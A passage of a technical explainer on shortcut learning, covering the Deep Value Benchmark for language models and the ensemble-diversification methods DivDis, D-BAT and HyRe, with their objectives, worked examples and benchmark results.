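The simplest version uses points on a plane instead of images. The training points lie only in the upper left and lower right quarters, so each coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly. The target data contain points from all four quarters. In Daniels and colleagues' version, the points cluster tightly in the middle of each quarter, so each coordinate resembles a feature that is either clearly present or clearly absent.

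Because researchers know which group every example belongs to, they can choose how often the concepts disagree in the target data. Daniels and colleagues made versions of their datasets with disagreement rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, so they could check whether a method works only at certain rates. Lee and colleagues instead varied the training data, using what they call the mix ratio. At a ratio of 0 the training correlation is complete, and at 1 the training data have the same mix of combinations as the target data.

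### The Deep Value Benchmark

Language models that act for people also have to work out from examples what those people want. Suppose someone always chooses doctors who explain the treatment options at length, and by coincidence all of these doctors practise family medicine. An AI assistant might learn to recommend doctors who explain the options at length, or to recommend family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests which kind of rule language models follow.

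They tied a "deep" value to a "shallow" preference in a series of choices by an imaginary user. In one example, the user chooses between two tools for analysing legal contracts. One avoids harming people and adapts to its users, and the other corrects its past errors and always behaves the same way. If the user always chooses the tool that avoids harm and adapts, either feature could be the reason. The test question swaps the shallow features, so the model has to predict whether the user would prefer a tool that avoids harm but doesn't adapt, or one that corrects errors and adapts.

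The deep values include justice, non-maleficence (not harming others) and tradition. Ashkinaze and colleagues took six from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and five from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. GPT-4o generated candidates for the shallow preferences, such as formal or informal address. Crowdworkers rated how shallow each candidate was, whether people would think one option better than the other, and how widely it applied. The researchers kept the best 20.

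The models received no additional training. Each prompt contained up to 40 of the user's past choices, followed by one test question that the model had to answer with "Option A" or "Option B". Each of the 400 combinations of values, preferences and settings was tested with three different numbers of past choices and ten questions for each number, for a total of 12,000 questions per model. The score is the share of answers that follow the deep value rather than the shallow preference, so random guessing gives 0.5.

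All nine models followed the shallow preference more often than the value, and the overall score was 0.30. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried asking the models to reason step by step before answering, and explicitly instructing them to generalise the deep value:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow the value | Told to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
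| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Reasoning lowered the overall score to 0.25, perhaps because the models' explanations often mentioned the shallow features. The explicit instruction raised the score only to 0.33. Larger models did not generally do better, and in three of five comparisons within a family the smaller model scored higher. Scores varied more with the user's preferred value, and were 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism.

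Showing the models more past choices barely changed the score, which was 0.31 with the fewest choices and 0.30 with 20 or 40, as one would expect when the correlation is complete.

When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models which values the options represented, the models matched the values to the options with high accuracy, so failure to recognise the values does not seem to explain the low scores. The models had more trouble inferring from a series of choices that a value was the reason for them.

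It is less clear that following the shallow preference is a mistake. The user is imaginary, and the past choices don't show whether the value or the preference was responsible. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the choice that fits the value is not always reasonable, because values are harder to see than surface features and don't always guide what people choose. Human participants correctly predicted the user's choice in 91% of cases, but they had been told which value the user preferred, so the result doesn't show how people would do on the models' task. Models given the explicit instruction to follow the value still mostly didn't, which removes some of the doubt about whether they were making a mistake.

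The test also defines success differently from HappyFaces. A model must give one answer, so it cannot show that it has found both explanations or ask the user which is right. The score therefore measures which rule a model uses by default, much as experiments on simplicity bias do for image classifiers. It does not measure whether the model could generate both rules if asked.

The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores may be a poor guide to the models of late 2026. On a related question, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines what else changes in some newer models when developers train them to follow a value. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes each of the open models Olmo-3 and Qwen-3 on one value at a time, and measured how often each model acted on other values in scenarios where two values conflicted.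 For example, if a model followed a second value in 60% of scenarios before training and 80% afterwards, training had closed half of the gap to 100%, so the effect was 0.5.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects before training. The similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them (correlation 0.05), while the similarity between the models' internal activity when applying the values predicted them better (0.45). Liu and colleagues did not tie values to shallow preferences, so their results can't show whether newer models would score higher on the Deep Value Benchmark. The results do suggest that a value's description is a poor guide to what a model will learn along with it.

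### What the benchmarks measure

In the image datasets, the designers know the correct label of every image before anyone trains a model. For example, the correct label for a waterbird pictured on land is "waterbird", regardless of what a classifier predicts. Researchers can therefore use the datasets to test whether a method recovers a hidden concept, but not how it would handle an indeterminate one, where some cases have no settled label.

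The designers also know there are two concepts to find, and they choose concepts that people can easily name. Many more rules may fit real training data, and nobody may know how many are worth separating. The reader who proposed clustering suggested that, for HappyFaces, a system ready for every possible split might need more than two classifiers.

Some rival rules also give the same answers on the target data. A HappyFaces classifier that appears to read the words could instead be measuring their length, since "HAPPY" has five letters and "SAD" has three. These rules agree on all four combinations, so the benchmark gives them the same score. If "MISERABLE" were written across a face, the length rule would probably label it "happy". A high score shows that a method separated the concepts the designers chose, but other ambiguities can remain.

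New situations also tend to differ from the training data in more than one way. In the paired-image datasets, the target images contain the same kinds of digits and vehicles as the training images, in new combinations. But photographs from a new hospital or nature reserve could also differ in lighting, camera and subject. Two classifiers could then disagree about them because of the camera, even if neither had learned the intended concept.

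The people who develop a method usually know what the benchmark contains, which can help them in ways that aren't available to engineers who don't know which misleading cue is in their data. The EffiSciences competition banned labelling images by hand and using other datasets, but allowed models already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A reader of EffiSciences' announcement asked whether someone could take such a model, pick out by hand the internal signals that seemed to respond to faces and not to text, and train a classifier on those. This would not require labelling images by hand, but it would use a person's knowledge that faces and text were the features to separate.

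## DivDis: training several heads and choosing one with a few labels

Lee and colleagues at Stanford University posted DivDis in February 2022 and published it in 2023. Its diversify step needs labelled training data and unlabelled target data, and its disambiguate step usually needs labels for a few target examples.

### The training objective

DivDis trains one network with several heads. The shared part of the network converts an image into a list of features, and each head is a final layer that predicts a label from them. Lee and colleagues usually use two heads. An extra head adds little computation because the heads share all the other weights.

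At each step of training, the network processes a batch of labelled training images and a batch of unlabelled target images. This takes about twice as much computation as a step of standard training. The procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce this total:

Σ Fit(*fᵢ*) + λ₁ Σ MI(*fᵢ*, *fⱼ*) + λ₂ Σ Reg(*fᵢ*)

Here *fᵢ* is head number *i*. The first and third sums run over all the heads, and the second runs over all pairs of different heads. Engineers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

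- Fit(*fᵢ*) is the head's error on the training data. It is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is low when the head gives a high probability to the correct labels. This term keeps every head training-consistent.
- MI(*fᵢ*, *fⱼ*) is the mutual information between two heads' labels for the target data. It measures how much one head's label reveals about the other's, and it is zero when the labels are statistically independent.
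- Reg(*fᵢ*) measures how far the head's overall mix of labels on the target data is from the mix that engineers expect. It stops a head from giving the same label to every target image.

The mutual information is

MI(*fᵢ*, *fⱼ*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) · log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / ( *p*(*a*) · *p*(*b*) ) ]

where the sum runs over every pair of labels *a* and *b*. The share of target images that get label *a* from head *i* and label *b* from head *j* is *p*(*a*, *b*). The share that get *a* from head *i*, whatever head *j* predicts, is *p*(*a*), and *p*(*b*) is the corresponding share for head *j*. In practice, the heads output probabilities instead of definite labels, so the procedure estimates these shares by averaging the probabilities over each batch.

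The third term has a similar form:

Reg(*fᵢ*) = Σ *p*(*a*) · log [ *p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*) ]

Here *q*(*a*) is the share of target images that engineers expect to have label *a*. If they have no better estimate, they can use the share in the training data.

### An example with 100 photographs

Suppose the target data are 100 photographs: 25 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 25 camels on grass and 25 camels on sand. One head labels them by animal and the other by background. Each head labels 50 photographs "cow", and each of the four pairs of labels occurs 25 times. Every *p*(*a*, *b*) is therefore 0.25, which equals *p*(*a*) · *p*(*b*) = 0.5 · 0.5. Their ratio is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the mutual information is zero.

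Now suppose both heads label by the animal. They label the same 50 photographs "cow" and the other 50 "camel". The pairs cow–cow and camel–camel each have a share of 0.5, twice the 0.25 that independence would give. The mutual information is 0.5 · log 2 + 0.5 · log 2 = log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

If the second head instead always gives the opposite label to the first, the pairs are "cow, camel" and "camel, cow", again with shares of 0.5. The mutual information is still 0.69, because each head's label determines the other's.

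The table compares four possible second heads when the first head labels by the animal and engineers expect equal numbers of cows and camels:

| Second head | Photographs on which the heads disagree | MI | Reg for the second head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels by the background | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the animal head | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Gives the opposite of the animal head | 100 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always answers "cow" | 50 | 0 | 0.69 |

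This is why Lee and colleagues penalise dependence rather than simply rewarding disagreement. The opposite head disagrees with the animal head twice as often as the background head does, but it relies on the same features as the animal head and has not learned a new concept. The objective needs its third term because a head that always predicts "cow" (last row) is independent of every other head, so the mutual information term does not penalise it.

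The objective still doesn't determine which rules the heads learn. If both heads correctly label the 50 photographs that resemble the training data, the mutual information is zero only if they disagree on all 50 of the others and each head labels exactly 25 of those "cow". Any 25 will do, and there are more than 100 trillion ways to choose them. One head learns to recognize animals and the other backgrounds only if those are the features the network learns most readily. This helps explain why the method's results depend heavily on the choice of network and the mix of target data, as Benoit, Jiang and colleagues found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023).

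### How the heads separate during training

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on the dataset of points on a plane. For roughly the first 100 steps, both heads learned much the same rule that standard training produces, and the mutual information between them rose. It then fell as the heads separated, until one relied on the horizontal coordinate and the other on the vertical one. The project page compares the penalty to a repulsive force between the heads.

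The researchers added noise to the horizontal coordinate, so that a rule based on it made some errors in training. One head still learned that rule despite simplicity bias.

They also trained 20 heads at once, each limited to separating the classes with a straight line. The lines spread across the whole range that fit the training points. In a version with three coordinates, independently trained networks all used a roughly equal mix of the three, whereas the DivDis heads each came much closer to relying on a single coordinate.

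### Three ways to choose a head

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to carry out the disambiguate step.

The first is to label the images on which the heads disagree most. The procedure adds up the differences between the heads' predictions for each target image, then ranks the images by this total. A person labels the top few, and engineers keep the head that gets the most of them right. Lee and colleagues used this method by default, with 16 labels in most experiments.

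Another option is to label a random sample of target images. People can do this before training begins, since the choice of images doesn't depend on the heads. But many of the labels may be wasted on images where the heads agree. On images that pair a handwritten digit with a vehicle, one label was enough to find the better head when Lee and colleagues chose the image based on the heads' disagreement, and a budget of 32 labels was enough when they chose images at random.

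The last option requires no target labels. Engineers use Grad-CAM to make a heat map for each head, showing which parts of an image most affected that head's prediction. Lee and colleagues did this for a training image containing a digit and a vehicle. Both heads gave the same label, but one heat map highlighted the digit and the other highlighted the vehicle. Someone who knows that the vehicle is the intended concept can then choose the second head. If the images come with object outlines, a program could compare the heat maps with the outlines instead.

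Heat maps are less useful when the rival concept is unknown or hard to see. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) discusses a related technique that divides images into segments and looks for recurring ones. The technique could find a misleading tag on an image, but not a misleading blur. Heat maps also don't show which feature a head uses within the region they highlight. On HappyFaces, a head that classifies by the word and a head that classifies by the word's length could produce the same map.

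### Results with complete correlations

On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary ensemble of two networks.

DivDis uses target labels to choose a head, so Lee and colleagues checked whether this step alone explained the difference. They used the same procedure to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble, and worst-group accuracy rose only to 36.0%. Choosing helped little because neither network had learned to recognise the birds well without the usual background. Most of the improvement therefore came from the diversify step.

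They also varied the number of target labels from 4 to 128, and compared DivDis with two other ways of using them. One adds examples that break the correlation, such as waterbirds on land, to the training data. The other trains a network in the standard way, then retrains its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. DivDis did better with 4 labels than either method with 128. But DivDis also trained on the unlabelled target images and the other two methods did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate how well each method uses labels.

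The table gives worst-group accuracies on six datasets with complete correlations. For CelebA-CC, Lee and colleagues used four pairs of attributes other than hair colour and gender. Group DRO is an earlier method that gives more weight to the groups on which a classifier does badly. Random guessing would score 33% on MultiNLI-CC, which has three labels here, and 50% on the others.

| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
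|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| MultiNLI-CC | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |
| CelebA-CC: open mouth, with lipstick as the cue | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC: "attractive", with smiling as the cue | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC: wavy hair, with high cheekbones as the cue | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC: heavy make-up, with big lips as the cue | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

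Group DRO's low scores are expected, because it needs exceptions to the correlation in the training data. The wavy hair result is more informative. DivDis did worse there than standard training, whose fairly good score suggests that wavy hair was not much harder to learn than high cheekbones.

The target data in Waterbirds-CC also suit the method. Landbirds make up about 80% of the birds on land and about 80% of those on water, so bird type and background are independent, which matches the assumption behind the mutual-information term.

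The third term of the objective was helpful but not essential. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.5% on Waterbirds-CC and from 71.5% to 67.6% on MultiNLI-CC, but barely changed on the first two CelebA-CC tasks.

On the images of digits and vehicles, DivDis recognised over 75% of the vehicles when digits and vehicles were perfectly correlated in the training data, while standard training and two earlier methods did no better than chance. The gap narrowed as Lee and colleagues added examples that broke the correlation. When the training data had the same mix as the target data, DivDis and standard training were about equally accurate.

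#### Four concepts at once

Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the training data, each of the four predicted the label perfectly. The table shows the best accuracy that any head achieved on each concept, along with the paper's upper bound for that concept. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

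| Concept | Two heads | Four heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two, but no head learned much about the CIFAR-10 photographs, the hardest of the four concepts. If that had been the intended concept, labels could not have helped, because there was no good head to choose. An earlier method that trained 16 separate networks reached 58.4% on the photographs, but it needed much more computation.

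### Results on medical images and standard benchmarks

The largest test used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images in which the task is to detect tumours. The training data contained 455,954 labelled images, and the target data contained 600,030 unlabelled images from a hospital not in the training data. DivDis was 90.4% accurate on the new hospital's images, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images.

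The Camelyon17 result shows that DivDis can work on a large dataset that nobody altered to create a complete correlation. But nobody knows which rival concepts the dataset contains, so the accuracy isn't enough to determine whether the heads learned two meaningful rules or one of them adapted better to the new hospital.

The chest X-rays are a clearer test because the rival concept is known to be the drain. Lee and colleagues measured the chance that a classifier gives a patient with a collapsed lung a higher score than a patient without one. For collapsed lungs not yet treated with a drain, this chance rose from 0.717 with standard training to 0.737 with DivDis, and for those with a drain it fell from 0.904 to 0.902. Both changes would be expected if the chosen head relied a little more on the lung and a little less on the drain, but the improvement is far smaller than on Waterbirds-CC.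 The researchers also had to know which patients had drains, because they selected the unlabelled images so that half showed one.

DivDis had mixed results on the original versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, in which the correlations are incomplete. Lee and colleagues compared it with JTT, a method that gives extra weight to training examples that a first model gets wrong:

| Dataset | Information used to tune the method | JTT | DivDis |
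|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | Average accuracy | 62.5% | 81.0% |
| CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | 81.1% | 55.0% |
| CelebA | Average accuracy | 40.6% | 55.0% |

The table shows worst-group accuracies. The rows for each dataset differ in whether engineers knew which group each image belonged to when they chose settings such as λ₁ and λ₂. DivDis was much better than JTT when they didn't have this information. When they did, it was no better, and on CelebA it was much worse.

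### Choosing the settings without target labels

Engineers who have only a few target labels also need a way to choose λ₁ and λ₂. The best values can differ a lot between datasets. For example, Lee and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 for Waterbirds-CC and 1,000 for MultiNLI-CC. They argued that accuracy on held-out training data is a good enough guide, because on Waterbirds and CelebA the settings that did well on it also had high worst-group accuracy on the target data.

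Daniels and colleagues dispute this for complete correlations, because a head that uses only the rival concept also gets a perfect score on held-out training data. They retested DivDis on datasets with complete correlations and found that its loss on held-out training data was roughly uncorrelated with its performance on target data. The two findings are compatible, since Lee and colleagues used the original datasets, where some held-out images break the correlation. But the objection is serious, because DivDis was designed to handle complete correlations.

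### Weighting many heads instead of choosing one

Some of the same researchers later asked whether a few labels could be useful without training the heads to differ. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) introduced HyRe in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. HyRe puts 100 heads on a shared network and adds the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each one. These additions keep the heads somewhat different, but the training objective doesn't penalise agreement between them.

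HyRe combines the predictions of all the heads instead of selecting one. It weights each head in proportion to *e*^(−*m*), where *m* is the number of mistakes the head makes on the labelled target examples. A head with no mistakes therefore gets about 7.4 times the weight of a head with two.

The main application was to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers according to how much people would like them. The training data for such a model combine the preferences of many people, so different heads can represent different tastes. On the RewardBench benchmark, a reward model with 2 billion parameters was 88.4% accurate, and an equally weighted average of 100 heads attached to that model was 87.1% accurate. Reweighting the heads gave 86.5% with one labelled example from each of the benchmark's datasets, 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten.

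HyRe did no better than weighting the heads equally on four other datasets, which included satellite images and photographs of wildlife from new places. The researchers suspect that none of the heads had learned the rule needed in these new settings. They also acknowledge that the heads are not guaranteed to stay different, and that reweighting them has no effect if they all learn the same rule.

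## D-BAT: training a second model to disagree with the first

D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) trains separate models one after another, whereas DivDis trains its heads together on a shared network. The first model learns from the training data in the standard way. The second has to fit the same data while giving different answers from the first on unlabelled target data. Pagliardini and colleagues posted D-BAT in February 2022, the same month as DivDis, and published it in 2023.

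Engineers want to know how many errors a model will make on new data. They can't count the errors without labels, but they can look for an upper limit on the number.

### From an unknown error to a second model

Suppose the first model, *h*₁, labels cows and camels by the background. Let *h*\* be the correct rule, and let *T* be the set of all rules that fit the training data. Let *D*(*h*, *h*′) be the share of target photographs that *h* and *h*′ label differently. The first model's error is then *D*(*h*₁, *h*\*), which is unknown because *h*\* is unknown.

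Pagliardini and colleagues assume that the correct rule also fits the training data, so it is somewhere in *T*. The first model's error therefore can't exceed its largest disagreement with any rule in *T*:

*D*(*h*₁, *h*\*) ≤ max { *D*(*h*₁, *h*) : *h* in *T* }

Engineers can estimate the right-hand side without target labels, because it only involves comparing predictions.

For example, suppose there are 100 target photographs, 25 of each combination of animal and background, and every rule in *T* correctly labels the 50 that resemble the training data. The rule that disagrees most with the background rule gives the opposite label to each of the other 50, so the background rule makes at most 50 errors. There are only two labels, so the opposite of the background rule's "camel" for a cow on sand is "cow", which is correct. The rule that disagrees most is therefore the animal rule, and the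 background rule makes exactly 50 errors.

This is why a second model should fit the training data and otherwise disagree with the first as much as possible. The second model represents the worst case for the first. Pagliardini and colleagues describe the goal as spreading the models across *T*, so that at least one is close to the correct rule, whichever rule that is.

Nobody can search all of *T*, so D-BAT trains the second model, *h*₂, to minimise a total of two terms:

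Fit(*h*₂) + α · *A*(*h*₁, *h*₂)

Fit(*h*₂) is the error on the training data, *A* measures how much the two models agree on the target data, and engineers choose the weight α. The second model's disagreement with the first then estimates the upper limit. This estimate can be too low, because training may not find the rule that disagrees most. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the limit then looks tight but may be false.

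### The agreement loss

With two labels, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the two models give to "cow" for one target photograph. The agreement loss for that photograph is

*A* = −log [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂ ]

The expression in brackets is the chance that the models would give different labels if each picked its label at random using its own probabilities. The loss is low when this chance is high:

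| First model's probability of "cow" | Second model's probability of "cow" | Chance of different labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | Any value | 0.50 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the first model gives both labels equal probability, so the loss is the same whatever the second model predicts. A photograph like this therefore has no effect on the second model's training.

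When there are more than two labels, D-BAT takes the label to which one of the models gives the highest probability and groups all the others together. If that label is "cow", the loss treats the task as a choice between "cow" and "not cow", so it doesn't matter which other animal the second model predicts.

Marchant and colleagues studied whether minimising losses of this kind produces the most disagreement possible, after allowing for errors on the training data. They proved that two losses from other methods can fail to do this when there are more than two labels, even with unlimited data and no restrictions on the model. They also proved that −log(1 − *p*) does not fail in this way, where *p* is the probability that the second model gives to the first model's label.

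They note that D-BAT's loss has no such guarantee. But when the first model assigns its label a probability of 1, the loss reduces to −log(1 − *p*), so the missing guarantee matters mainly when the first model's prediction is uncertain.

### Why D-BAT trains the models in sequence

The derivation also works with the two models swapped, which suggests training them together. Pagliardini and colleagues tried this and found it unstable. In an example with points on a plane, training the models one after the other produced the simplest rule and then a slightly more complex one. Training them together produced two rules that were still relatively simple but more complex than either of these. The simplest rule is worth keeping because engineers don't know in advance which feature is misleading, and that rule may be the intended one.

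Training in sequence works well if the first model learns a single concept. Daniels and colleagues argue that it often doesn't when neither concept is much easier to learn than the other. Standard training then tends to put the boundary between the classes through the examples on which the concepts disagree. The first model might then give a cow on sand a probability of about 0.5, as in the last row of the table above.

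On the original Waterbirds dataset, where the correlation between bird type and background is incomplete, D-BAT averaged 60.2% accuracy at recognising birds, compared with 84.7% for standard training. Its accuracy also varied widely between runs. Training the first model on background labels instead, so that it learned a clear rival concept, raised D-BAT's accuracy to 89.6%.

Pagliardini and colleagues had reported 88.7% on Waterbirds without background labels. Part of the gap may be due to how the two teams chose their settings. Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the target data, whereas Daniels and colleagues used held-out training data.

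### A case in which the second model must learn the other feature

Pagliardini and colleagues proved that D-BAT separates colour from shape in a simple case. Imagine objects that are red or blue, and either circles or squares. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The training data contain equal numbers of red circles, labelled 1, and blue squares, labelled 0. Colour and shape therefore predict the label equally well.
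- The first model has learned to use only colour, and it is completely certain of its answers.
- The target data contain only the two missing combinations, red squares and blue circles, in equal numbers.

The first model labels red squares 1 and blue circles 0. Writing *P*₂ for the second model's probabilities, the average agreement loss is

½ [ −log *P*₂(0 | red square) − log *P*₂(1 | blue circle) ]

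This is zero only if the second model is certain that red squares are 0 and blue circles are 1. The training data determine its other two answers:

| Object | First model | Second model | Reason for the second model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | Fits the training data |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | Fits the training data |
| Red square | 1 | 0 | Disagrees with the first model |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | Disagrees with the first model |

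The second model labels every circle 1 and every square 0, so it uses only shape.

The proof is short because there are only four kinds of object and the second model has no third feature to use. The assumption about the target data also matters, because if that data included red circles, the agreement loss would push the second model to label them 0 while the training data would push it to label them 1. D-BAT therefore works best when the two concepts disagree on all the target data, as Benoit and colleagues later showed.

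### Results

Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of models on six datasets. In three of them, two features are completely correlated in the training data. In Colored-MNIST, each handwritten digit has its own colour during training and a random colour in the test. The other two of these three datasets pair a digit with an item of clothing or a vehicle, and the digit is random in the test.

The remaining datasets are more natural: Waterbirds, the Camelyon17 tissue images, and Office-Home, which contains pictures of 65 kinds of object in several visual styles. The Office-Home models learned from product pictures and clip art and were tested on real-world images.

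On five of the datasets, the researchers ran two versions of the experiment, one with unlabelled images from the same distribution as the test images and one with unlabelled images from a different distribution. In the second version, the unlabelled images for the vehicle task paired digits with frogs, cats and other things that were neither cars nor trucks. For Camelyon17, they came from a hospital that supplied neither training nor test images.

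The table gives test accuracies. For D-BAT, it shows the better of the two models.

| Dataset | Standard training, same distribution | D-BAT, same distribution | Standard training, different distribution | D-BAT, different distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digits and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digits and vehicles (MNIST-CIFAR) | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
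| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

Standard training did little better than guessing on the three datasets with complete correlations, and D-BAT did much better. (Guessing scores 10% on the first version of Colored-MNIST. The second version has only five digits, so guessing scores 20%.)

The researchers picked the better model using labelled validation images. For the datasets with complete correlations, these images had random colours or digits, so many of them broke the correlation. The scores therefore show that one of the two models had learned the intended concept, but they don't show how few labels a person would need to identify it.

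Unlabelled images from a different distribution still helped, but usually less. On digits and vehicles, the improvement over standard training shrank from 23.3 percentage points to 8. A likely reason is that neither "car" nor "truck" is correct for a frog. Disagreeing about frogs can discourage the second model from relying on the digit, but it teaches it little about telling cars from trucks.

The result on Camelyon17 is the most impressive of the three on natural datasets and the hardest to interpret. The best value of α was 0.000001, so the agreement loss had very little weight in training. As with DivDis on this dataset, the higher accuracy doesn't show which concepts the models learned. On Office-Home, D-BAT's single models did not outperform standard ones by more than the variation between runs.

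D-BAT's loss also had little effect in a much larger experiment. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) used it to train five models on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. On lightly corrupted images, the five models together gave an average of 1.04 different labels per image, compared with 1.09 for an ordinary ensemble. The difference was larger on images from outside the ImageNet categories, where they gave 1.91, compared with 1.23.

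To save computation, Rubinstein and colleagues slightly changed the D-BAT method that Pagliardini and colleagues designed. They trained all five models at the same time and adjusted only the last two layers of each. If those layers receive only features that suit one concept, they cannot learn another, whatever loss is used.

### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Engineers who have no target labels can't choose between the models, but they can average the models' predictions. Suppose one model assigns a 90% probability of "cow" to an image of a cow on sand, and the other assigns 10%. The average is 50%, so the engineers know not to trust either model's confident answer. If both models had learned the background rule, the average would be 10%, which wouldn't reveal the problem.

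Pagliardini and colleagues tested this with models trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They made artificial images by mixing a zero and a one in different proportions. Some proportions were below 0% or above 100%, which gave images unlike any real digit. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only about images near the boundary between the two classes. D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain about strange images far from the boundary, although their uncertainty varied a lot between runs. All the ensembles were about 99% accurate on real zeros and ones.

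In another test, they trained ensembles of four models on five of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and used the other five as unlabelled data. They then showed the ensembles images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different categories. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen label a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. Accuracy on familiar images was almost the same, at 92% for ordinary ensembles and 91.2% for D-BAT. The CIFAR-100 images were new to the D-BAT models but were still small photographs of objects, much like the unlabelled data, so the test doesn't show how the models would respond to something very different.

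An average of 50% can also mean that both models are undecided, perhaps because the photograph is blurred. The difference matters if the engineers plan to ask a person for labels, because a label for the cow on sand would show which rule to use, but a label for the blurred photograph might not.

Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a score that measures disagreement directly. For each label, it takes the highest probability that any of the models gives to that label, and then adds these up. (They also divide by the number of labels, which doesn't change the ranking of images.) With two models and two labels, the scores are:

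| The models' probabilities of "cow" | Average | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

They used both measures to tell ordinary ImageNet images from images outside its categories. They scored each measure by the chance that it rates a random image from outside the categories as more unfamiliar than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the models trained with D-BAT's loss, the average scored 0.916 and the disagreement score 0.939. For the ordinary ensemble, the average scored 0.911 and the disagreement score only 0.589. Measuring disagreement directly therefore helped only when the models had been trained to differ.

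More disagreement between models isn't always better. Rubinstein and colleagues also developed a method that makes the models disagree about difficult training images, so it needs no separate unlabelled data. The version that was best at detecting corrupted images gave five different labels to almost every image, including ordinary ones, on which its accuracy was 1%. Engineers could use it to detect corrupted images, but none of its labels would be worth choosing.

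### How unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut

Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a poor choice of unlabelled data can give the second model a new shortcut. This happens when telling the unlabelled data from the training data is easier than learning another feature.

Suppose all the training photographs of cows and camels were taken by day and all the unlabelled ones at night. The second model could learn to classify by background in daylight and give the opposite answer at night. It would fit the training data perfectly and disagree with the first model on every unlabelled photograph, so both terms of the objective would be low. But it would have learned nothing about animals, and would label a cow on sand "camel" by day and a cow on grass "camel" at night.

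Large networks can find such shortcuts more easily, and Pagliardini and colleagues found that these networks needed a smaller α. The best values ranged from 1 to 0.000001. A small α also helps when the unlabelled data are similar to the training data. The first model is then right about many of the unlabelled images, and strong pressure to disagree would make the second model get them wrong.

Engineers can try to make unlabelled images instead of collecting them. Pagliardini and colleagues did this successfully in their two-dimensional example by altering the training points until the models disagreed about them. They report that this doesn't work for deep networks and complex images, because changes too small to matter to a person are usually enough to make two networks disagree. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) instead describes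 training 100 models to disagree about images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

The shortcut is less harmful if engineers only want to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30% of the images in each training batch, then trains several heads to label the clear images correctly and disagree about the blurred ones. Heads that responded only to the blur would still give a useful warning about blurred images, but they wouldn't give a person a new concept to choose.

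## The EPFL study: how much of the set of fitting rules these methods find

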